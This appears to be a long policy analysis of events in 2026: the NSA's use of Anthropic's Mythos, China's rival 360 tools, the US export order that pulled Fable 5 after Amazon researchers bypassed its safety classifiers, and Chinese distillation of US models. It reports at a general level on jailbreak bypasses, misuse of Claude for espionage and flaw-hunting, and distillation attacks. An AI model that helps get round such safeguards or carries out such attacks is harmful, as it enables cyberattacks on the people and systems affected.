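Some evidence comes from real, well-guarded systems, but accounts of it differ. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June that Mythos had broken into almost all of America's classified systems within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US agency for electronic spying, and US Cyber Command, which runs military operations in computer networks. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) reports a weaker version from an unnamed official, who said that Anthropic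 and the intelligence agencies had tested the model together. According to the official, the model identified certain flaws within hours but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. The NSA declined to comment.

I would rely on the official's version, which is narrower and separates finding a flaw from using it. Even that version gives Chinese officials reason to worry, because if Mythos can quickly find flaws in systems that American agencies work hard to protect, it can probably find them in Chinese government systems too.

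### What the NSA does with Mythos

Axios first reported on 19 April, citing two sources, that the NSA had access to Mythos. At the time, the military was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security. Most other organisations with access were scanning their own systems, but it was unclear what the NSA was doing with the model. The agency breaks into foreign networks and also helps to protect American ones, so its access alone doesn't show whether it uses Mythos for attack or defence.

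In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was using Mythos for offensive cyber operations. According to TechSpot's summary of the report, Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the agency to advise on the model and adapt it to particular tasks. A person close to the arrangement told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran.

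The reporting on the NSA's use of Anthropic's Mythos model is the best public evidence for the Chinese fear, but it comes from anonymous sources and doesn't establish the most important fact, whether the NSA has used the model in live operations. Curry (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*, says this is unclear. The agency reportedly tried the model on its own systems first and then on Microsoft's. "Offensive operations" can mean preparing tools and rehearsing attacks as well as carrying them out, and nobody has confirmed that Anthropic engineers took part in any actual hacking.

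*Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late June that some of the NSA could no longer use the newest version of Mythos, though earlier versions might still have been available. By late August the agency wanted access to all AI models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The article also describes the agency's leading part in the government's voluntary testing programme, which lets officials examine a new model for up to a month before its public release. From Beijing's point of view, an agency whose job includes spying on China may get new American models before Chinese defenders know what those models can do.

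No US or Chinese official has said publicly that the United States has used Mythos against a Chinese network. Chen would have had good reason to publish an example if he had one. But his silence is only weak evidence that there was no attack, because victims can rarely tell whether a person or a model found the flaw that an attacker used, and intelligence services often hide what they have detected.

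There is more evidence on whether American agencies keep software flaws secret. The US government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to report a flaw to the software's maker or keep it for intelligence work. In 2017 hackers used a leaked NSA tool, built on a Windows flaw the agency had kept secret, to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals and Chinese universities. No public evidence shows that the NSA is withholding flaws found by Mythos, but it would be odd if the agency reported every one.

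### China's reporting rule and its use of Claude

American analysts accuse China of much the same thing, citing its rules on reporting flaws. Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it, often before a patch exists. The analysts say the reports reach the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers can use the flaws until the makers fix them.

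A government that wants to protect its networks has good reason to ask for early warning of flaws, and the rule doesn't tell anyone to pass them to hackers. But if the analysts are right, Chen's own ministry receives a steady supply of the same secret flaws that he fears the US knowing about. Companies have to report them by law, whereas the NSA mostly has to find flaws itself or buy them.

Chinese hackers have also used American models. Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) reports that in November 2025 Anthropic accused Beijing of using Claude to automate parts of an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations worldwide. Anthropic favours strict controls on China, so Chinese officials have grounds to doubt its claim, but it was reporting the misuse of its own product, which a company doesn't do lightly. China routinely denies carrying out cyberattacks.

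Martin describes a second disclosure, made days before Chen's article. Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group had used Claude to run a largely automated search for software flaws and had found several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two of the people involved as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group presumably used a public version of Claude. If students could do this with a weaker model, China still has American tools for finding flaws despite its exclusion from Mythos.

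Martin also mentions leaked technical documents that appeared to show a Chinese state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on the critical infrastructure of neighbouring countries. Its operators may also have used it to train AI for such attacks. As Axios notes, neither government can easily call for restraint while both are testing what frontier models can do in an attack.

### 360's answer to Mythos

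China's nearest public equivalent to Project Glasswing comes from Zhou's company, 360. In April, weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 360 said that a group of cooperating AI agents had helped it find about 1,000 flaws, including some it used at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. it-daily's *AI vulnerability scanning* reports that Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese hacking at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, examined these claims for the Natto Thoughts blog.

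Benincasa thought 360 was presenting itself as a direct competitor to Mythos. He told Insurance Journal (2026) that even if the company had overstated some results, the underlying abilities were maturing. Other experts were more cautious about the comparison, according to OODA Loop's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*. To them, 360's system seemed to speed up separate stages of the research, which would make it a useful aid for experts, whereas Anthropic had shown Mythos Preview doing the whole task largely by itself.

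At the June conference 360 launched two products, Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen. Tulongfeng looks for flaws in open-source code, operating systems, office software and platforms for AI agents. Yitianzhen helps defend systems by sorting through security alerts, deciding which matter and coordinating the response. Zhou said that China should not simply copy the American approach of relying on huge computing power and ever stronger models. 360 instead combines existing language models with its experts' methods and its database of known flaws.

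According to 360, Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws by the time of the launch, and regulators had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3%. 360 didn't say how many the regulators had reviewed, so the rest may still be awaiting review. Anthropic also had a large backlog. The more serious problem is that a count of flaws doesn't show how well the system can write working exploits, the skill in which Mythos stood out most clearly. Zhou claimed that Tulongfeng had the same abilities as Mythos, but The Decoder could not verify this because 360 had not offered independent tests or benchmark results.

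The customer list is more convincing than the performance claims. 360 gave first access to Chinese infrastructure operators and to companies that make domestic alternatives to foreign technology, including the operating-system makers Kylin and UnionTech, the chip designers Hygon, Phytium and Biren, and the database company Dameng. Glasswing partners have little reason to examine most of these companies' products, so even a tool much weaker than Mythos could find flaws in them that nobody else had looked for.

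Emilio Iasiello, a former US government cyber analyst, is more pessimistic in OODA Loop's *China's Mythos Moment*. He argues that tools for finding flaws mainly help attackers, because defenders must still check, test and install every repair. He also thinks Beijing is using 360's announcement to signal that it considers automatic flaw-finding a national capability worth state funding. The first argument is strong, and the slow progress of Glasswing's repairs supports it. The second is a lot to infer from a company's product launch, although regulators evidently see some of what Tulongfeng finds.

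### How far Chinese models trail

The public evidence on this is thin. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that Chinese developers and makers of open models could match Mythos within six to twelve months, and researchers at the cloud security company Wiz agreed, according to OODA Loop. The six-month mark passed in October. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* reports that Zhou conceded in June that Chinese models were still 20 to 30% behind American ones. That percentage is hard to interpret without a common test, but the admission fits poorly with his claim that Tulongfeng already equals Mythos.

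General-purpose Chinese models have come closer to American ones. By July, Reuters considered GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, nearly as capable as leading American models at a fraction of the price. However, a model can be good at ordinary programming but poor at turning a flaw into a working attack, as Claude Opus 4.6 was in Anthropic's Firefox tests.

The gap is probably smaller for finding flaws. More than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the US government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons. Finley reports that many of these experts and executives regularly used other models for security work, including open-source ones. They wanted a US restriction lifted, which gave them a reason to play down the danger, but Epoch AI had also found little clear evidence that Mythos was far ahead at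 finding flaws.

This weakens the part of Zhou's argument that matters most for defence. China needs to find flaws to repair its own systems, and it can already do much of that with the models it has. Mythos has a clearer lead in writing exploits, so Chinese officials have more reason to fear what an American agency could do with a flaw than to think that only Americans can find it. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned in June that frontier models could change hacking within months. Martin reports that by mid-September the number of reported flaws had reached record levels, but without a matching rise in cyberattacks.

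## The US order that cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American officials feared that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use Anthropic's models. On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Lutnick withdrew the requirement 18 days later, before any court had ruled on whether he had the power to impose it.

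### A voluntary scheme, then a letter

On 2 June President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which invited but did not require AI companies to cooperate with the government. Its main provision directed an NSA-led group to design a voluntary testing programme that would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could work together on software flaws.

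Trump could hardly have made either scheme compulsory. In an analysis of the order, Just Security pointed out that he had not invoked any statute that would let him require permits, and that Congress had not passed a new one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes a clause that rules out reading the order as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

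A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. On Fable 5, the public version, smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange and block anything that looks like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. Only these safeguards kept ordinary Fable 5 users from the abilities that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview in April.

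The government knew about the launch in advance. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that US officials, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards, and that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of hacking help at once. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said the government had approved the release, which would mean it reversed itself within three days.

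The government issued the order because it learned of a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence "until further notice" before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person anywhere (Bloomberg, 2026). Under US export law, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. The requirement therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

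The order formally required a licence for foreign access, but no foreign user had one, so that access had to end at once. Lutnick threatened Anthropic with "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if it failed to comply. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

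Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after that. Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that let some customers have Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to its own foreign employees, or to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He did not mention Fable 5, which had prompted the dispute.

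On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models. In a public statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said he based the decision on a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. In export law, diversion means that an item ends up with someone other than the approved user. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July.

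In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The change also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The company promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help officials test them, computing capacity for joint research, and advance copies of its reports on misuse.

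Lutnick's withdrawal letter lists three shorter commitments from Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter includes no test for deciding whether either has happened and no right to a hearing.

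### Who could use Mythos 5 afterwards

According to Anthropic's announcement, Fable 5 returned for users everywhere, but Mythos 5 returned only for the American organisations approved on 26 June. Anthropic was still discussing with the government when other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have it. News reports disagree about how widely Mythos 5 returned, and Free Press Journal, for example, reported that Anthropic was restoring global access to both models. A note dated 1 July at the top of the announcement partly explains the confusion, because it says that access to both is restored without mentioning the limits on Mythos 5.

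The narrower account is correct. It matches the second letter and is consistent with Anthropic's later product pages. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, to a small set of vetted organisations, and it still limits Mythos 5.2 to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists. The general public never had access to a Mythos model.

After 30 June, however, export rules no longer required this limit, because Lutnick had withdrawn the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic chose to keep Mythos 5 from most customers and continued to consult officials about whom to add. When it reorganised its access programme in October, it gave the government a role in reviewing applicants for the highest tier.

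### The law behind the letter

Lutnick relied on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick combined it with section 744.22 of the export regulations, which allows is-informed letters where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

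Section 4817 requires officials to consult other agencies and notify the public before they identify a technology as "emerging". On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions, set out in Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). Among other things, they asked whether the department had followed this procedure, what evidence there was of a military-intelligence risk, and whether the department had tested competing models against the same standard.

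Lawyers questioned whether the regulations control models. The regulations cover "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick identified no item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was needed, and that even the AI Diffusion Rule had covered only a model's weights.

Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights best fit the definition. But they stay on the company's servers, so a control on them would affect Anthropic's foreign researchers and hardly any customers. Rozenshtein suggests instead treating dangerous answers as the controlled technology. If a model explains how to build a hacking tool that already needs a licence, that explanation is arguably information needed to develop the tool. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*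 replies that Lutnick's letter covered the models themselves and did not mention particular answers.

Using a model over the internet may not count as exporting it, even if the model is controlled technology. BIS issued opinions to that effect in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and they were still on its website in June. A deemed export also requires someone to "release" technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. Fable 5 users send requests and receive answers without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code.

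The Harvard essay predicts that the government will reply that access alone might give away the technology, through distillation. But the regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to parts of the source code. This similar case supports Anthropic's side but doesn't settle the matter, because the regulators wrote an exception for object code and have written none for AI models.

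The order was also surprisingly broad. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about military intelligence a factual basis, but knows of no earlier case in which BIS used this provision to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The essay in the Harvard Law Review calls the choice odd because the provision concerns a short list of countries. The Commerce Department could defend the breadth as a precaution. As Rozenshtein explains, a blanket rule makes sense if the safeguards are too weak to stop dangerous answers, but Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether they were.

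Rozenshtein called the order's legal authority plausible three days after it was issued, before the letter was public. The Harvard essay, written with the letter's text available, called that authority "novel and uncertain". The essay is the better guide because the weakest point in the legal case is how well the wording of Lutnick's letter fits the rules he cited.

### A bill and a lawsuit

The Remote Access Security Act would remove part of the doubt by making it much easier to treat API access as an export, but officials would still have to show that they have the authority to control a given model. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), and the Senate sent it to its banking committee. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) lists no further step by June. When the bill's Senate sponsors,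 Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden, introduced their version, they argued that the 2018 act does not explicitly address remote access (Office of Senator McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025)).

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American start-up that builds software for drafting and managing lawsuits, sued the government in a federal court in Washington. The company had a contract to use Fable 5. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that it also employed developers who worked from Canada, so it depended on foreigners having access.

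Legion argued that no export classification covers cloud access to a model, and that the directive exceeded the powers Congress had granted (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026)). It also argued that the model and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions on free-speech grounds. That protection is part of sanctions law, so it would have helped Legion less against a directive issued under the export-control act.

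Legion dropped the case once Fable 5 was available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The firm represented Legion, so it is not a neutral critic of the order. Because the case ended without a ruling, the Commerce Department can use the same argument again, and a company that receives such a letter still can't know whether a judge would uphold it.

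### Was the danger real?

The government gave its reasons mostly outside the letter. David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead official on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown how to bypass Fable 5's guardrails. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after it refused. Sacks said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

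Anthropic replied that the report showed only a narrow bypass, which had turned up a few minor flaws. It argued that no developer could release a model if the government recalled every one with a weakness of that size, since nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. The company did want officials to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear technical standards.

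The tests Anthropic later published support its view of this particular report. Several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it used, so others can repeat the comparison.

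The government had some reason to worry. Officials had to decide within days whether a small gap in the model's safeguards might lead to a bigger one, and the version without safeguards was the best hacking tool anyone had tested. Anthropic, too, expected someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. But an order that takes a product away from hundreds of millions of people needs better evidence than this. Lutnick's letter to the company contained no technical details, and Anthropic says officials described the bypass only verbally.

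The dispute also followed months of hostility. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had declared it a supply-chain risk. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking skills. These facts are some evidence of a grudge, though Amazon, which stood to profit from Anthropic's success, had no obvious reason to invent the problem.

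### Licensing without rules

Critics from different political camps concluded that the United States now licenses frontier models without admitting it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called this the worst kind of licensing system because officials act after a release and have no agreed threshold for danger. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argued that a formal regulator modelled on the agency that approves medicines would be a bad idea but still better than the current arrangement. Such a regulator has to publish its reasons, follow a set procedure and answer to Congress, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private.

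The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, takes much the same view. It concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, and that a president may need some power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. But it objects that a president who can approve models in secret can also favour companies that please him and punish those that don't.

OpenAI's next release gave the critics another example. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, the company announced GPT-5.6 but offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said officials had asked for this after seeing the model's abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news", since the company had planned to release the model to everyone that day. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the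 government had vetted the first users. On 8 July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch.

OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 is the strongest evidence that the practice had spread beyond one company. OpenAI is not known to have received an export-control letter, and the government's request was legally voluntary. But the request was hard to refuse, because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its best product for two weeks and knew the government may do the same to it. OpenAI might have delayed the model briefly anyway, since it already had a policy of giving its most capable hacking models to vetted users first, though Altman's complaint suggests it would not have.

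In early August the administration completed the framework that the June order had called for, but did not publish it. The framework lets the government look at American models early, but outsiders don't know how officials decide which models it covers or what a developer must show to pass. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it leaves out open-weight models and depends on cooperation from developers, which Chinese laboratories were never likely to offer. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two leading Chinese models.

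### Allies without access

The shutdown confirmed foreign governments' old worry about depending on American technology. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the first time Washington had in effect used a "kill switch" on AI systems abroad. Politicians in several countries responded by calling for sovereign AI, meaning models and data centres under their own control. Within three days, France's AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, published *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note urging Europe to become more independent.

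The European Commission was more restrained at first. Its spokesperson, quoted by Euronews (2026), acknowledged that such models raise serious security concerns but also help defenders. On 15 June the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, objected more openly, writing that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026). Brussels then opened talks with the White House. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) notes that even the EU's cybersecurity agency had lost access, and that Europeans now had to negotiate with the US government for a product they bought from a company.

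The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, happened to meet in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" and feared that the United States would start using AI as a weapon against its allies. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argued that because allies share technology and have connected financial systems, everyone benefits when all of them can use the best models (The National (2026)).

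At the summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give approved countries or companies access to advanced American models. Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* reports that the talks were mainly with Lutnick, and that one purpose was to help G7 countries defend themselves against rivals such as China. Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that President Macron expected progress within weeks.

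Nine days later, Lutnick used the phrase "trusted partners" but applied it to a list of American institutions. Their foreign employees could use Mythos 5, while European agencies and banks could not. Allied users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, when everyone else did, so the summit does not seem to have won them special treatment. The summit may have added to the pressure on Washington to end the ban quickly. American officials also had a commercial motive for ending it, because customers who fear losing a model overnight have a reason to buy elsewhere. Stratfor warned that such limits could help Chinese companies sell their models abroad.

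### How far China was the target

The order had little direct effect on China because Anthropic already barred users there and Chinese-owned companies everywhere. The shutdown mostly cut off people from countries the US government considers friendly, as well as Americans.

Lutnick's letter mentioned China and Russia, but this is weaker evidence of his motives than it seems. Section 744.22 applies only if there is a risk involving one of the countries it covers, so any letter that relied on it had to claim such a risk.

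It is still reasonable to think that China was a large part of the worry. People can get around company bans, and Anthropic had accused Chinese state hackers of using Claude for espionage in 2025. A rule that covered only China would not have stopped an intelligence officer from opening an account from a third country. Semafor also reports that American officials were concerned about Mythos going to partners with close links to China, and they apparently had a South Korean telephone company in mind. That concern would explain why they approved only American organisations at first, and why they restricted Mythos 5 as well, although Amazon's report was about Fable 5.

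The way the dispute ended suggests that keeping out Chinese intelligence was not the main aim. If it had been, Washington would probably have asked for better identity checks or closer screening of foreign partners. Anthropic's published commitments deal with safeguards, testing and early access for the government, and none covers identity checks or partner screening, though its private undertakings may go further. As quoted by Axios, the exemption of 26 June also covered foreign employees without singling out Chinese citizens. A Chinese spy could also have got the particular results in Amazon's report from Kimi K2.7.

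This evidence suggests that officials mainly wanted to force Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model they thought unsafe, and that export control was the quickest tool they had. The risk from China gave them the legal ground to use it and probably some of their urgency, but it does not explain why they cut off Canada and France.

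## The dispute over Chinese firms copying US models

The June order dealt with foreigners who might use an American model to break into computers. American laboratories had already been complaining that Chinese companies were using their models to train competing ones. Anthropic published figures on this in February 2026, and the US government made the same accusation in April. By October, the government had accused six companies by name but had imposed no new export restrictions on them for copying. Meanwhile, American businesses were building products on Chinese models.

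### How distillation works

A developer who distils a model trains a new model, the student, on the answers of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer writes many questions, sends them to the teacher and keeps the good answers. Training then adjusts the student's weights to make those answers more likely, and the student usually gets better at similar questions too. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, so an ordinary customer with API access can do this.

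AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. It describes a small example from 2024, in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was that one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

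The teacher can also write out its reasoning step by step, so that the student learns how to reach an answer. Or it can invent practice tasks and grade the student's attempts. Those grades can be used in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from the attempts that score well.

Distillation passes on only what the developer's questions cover, so asking the teacher model about programming makes the student model better at programming without copying the teacher's other abilities. The student must already be a capable language model, and training one takes a great many chips. The teacher's safeguards probably don't carry over, because a developer has no reason to collect its refusals. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that heavy reliance on distillation would leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

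Distillation is a legitimate technique. Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a US Senate committee in April that large AI companies routinely distil their own models, as Google does to make its fast, cheap Gemini Flash series. Academics distil other companies' models for research. The dispute is over permission, because OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems.

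### Bans on Chinese customers

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. In September 2025, Anthropic went further and banned any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in a country it doesn't serve. A Chinese laboratory could no longer open an account through a subsidiary in Singapore. RTÉ quotes Anthropic's warning that such subsidiaries could build applications that ended up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence services.

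Chinese companies such as Ant Financial and ByteDance were still using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, despite the ban, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides*. But the ban simplified Anthropic's later complaints, because any account a Chinese-owned laboratory opened now broke the rules, however the laboratory used the answers.

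### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported attempts to copy their models. Google described one involving 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) gave by far the most detail. In it, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June Anthropic made a larger accusation in a letter to two senators, alleging that Alibaba had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts in just over six weeks, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026).

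| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities or period named by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, marking answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | programming, data analysis, working as an agent |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |

Anthropic counted these exchanges in its own records. It linked accounts to a laboratory using IP addresses, request metadata and the computers involved. In some cases, other companies had also observed the same people's activity. Anthropic traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched some Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff.

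The MiniMax case is the most convincing. Anthropic noticed the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could later compare the timing with MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. An ordinary customer might also switch to a better model, but rarely so fast and on such a scale.

The totals are less certain than the identifications. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's records, and an exchange with a suspect account may not have been used for training. US agencies later reported that MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming. That broke Anthropic's access rules, but using Claude to fix a bug isn't distillation. Anthropic also had a political interest, since it supports chip controls and argued that people had mistaken the Chinese laboratories' progress for proof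 that the controls don't work.

The letter about Alibaba warned that distillation would help China match the abilities of Mythos Preview. There is no public evidence that Alibaba had access to that restricted model. Answers from weaker Claude models could improve Alibaba's programming models but couldn't directly pass on Mythos's distinctive skill at writing exploits.

### Washington's response

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. He conceded in his memorandum that the copies lack the full abilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) adds that he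 doubted their abilities would hold up over time. Lawfare's commentators welcomed the "governmental fist-shaking" but didn't expect the plan to frighten Chinese laboratories.

In July Kratsios wrote on X that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and had used Anthropic's Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3. He did not explain how the government knew this (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, raised the possibility of sanctions.

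On 8 September, the NSA, CISA (the US government's cybersecurity agency) and the FBI (2026) gave the fullest official account in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the "core" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies advised American companies to share information about suspects and subtly alter the answers those suspects receive.

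US officials have found it harder to agree on a punishment. Sun Media, a Taiwanese news service, reports that the White House considers existing laws on computer fraud and trade secrets inadequate for large-scale distillation. Trade-secret law is hard to apply because AI companies sell their models' answers to anyone with an account, which makes it difficult to argue that the answers are secret.

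The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would create a public list of companies that distil American models without permission, and a basis for sanctions against them. By late July the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. Critics told Sun Media that the bill relies too heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service, which are private contracts that the company can rewrite at will. They wanted the bill to cover only deliberate account fraud combined with systematic copying, and to require a public summary of the evidence against each listed company. The request for evidence summaries seems especially reasonable, because most of the evidence so far has come from the accusers' own records. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass the bill.

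A more modest bipartisan bill from October would have NIST, a federal standards body, write guidance on countering distillation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Officials could already act without Congress by adding companies to the Entity List. Freifeld reported in June that a committee of several agencies had judged DeepSeek a national security risk, but that the Commerce Department was holding off to avoid a clash with Beijing. By mid-October the government had still listed no company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou Zhou, 2026).

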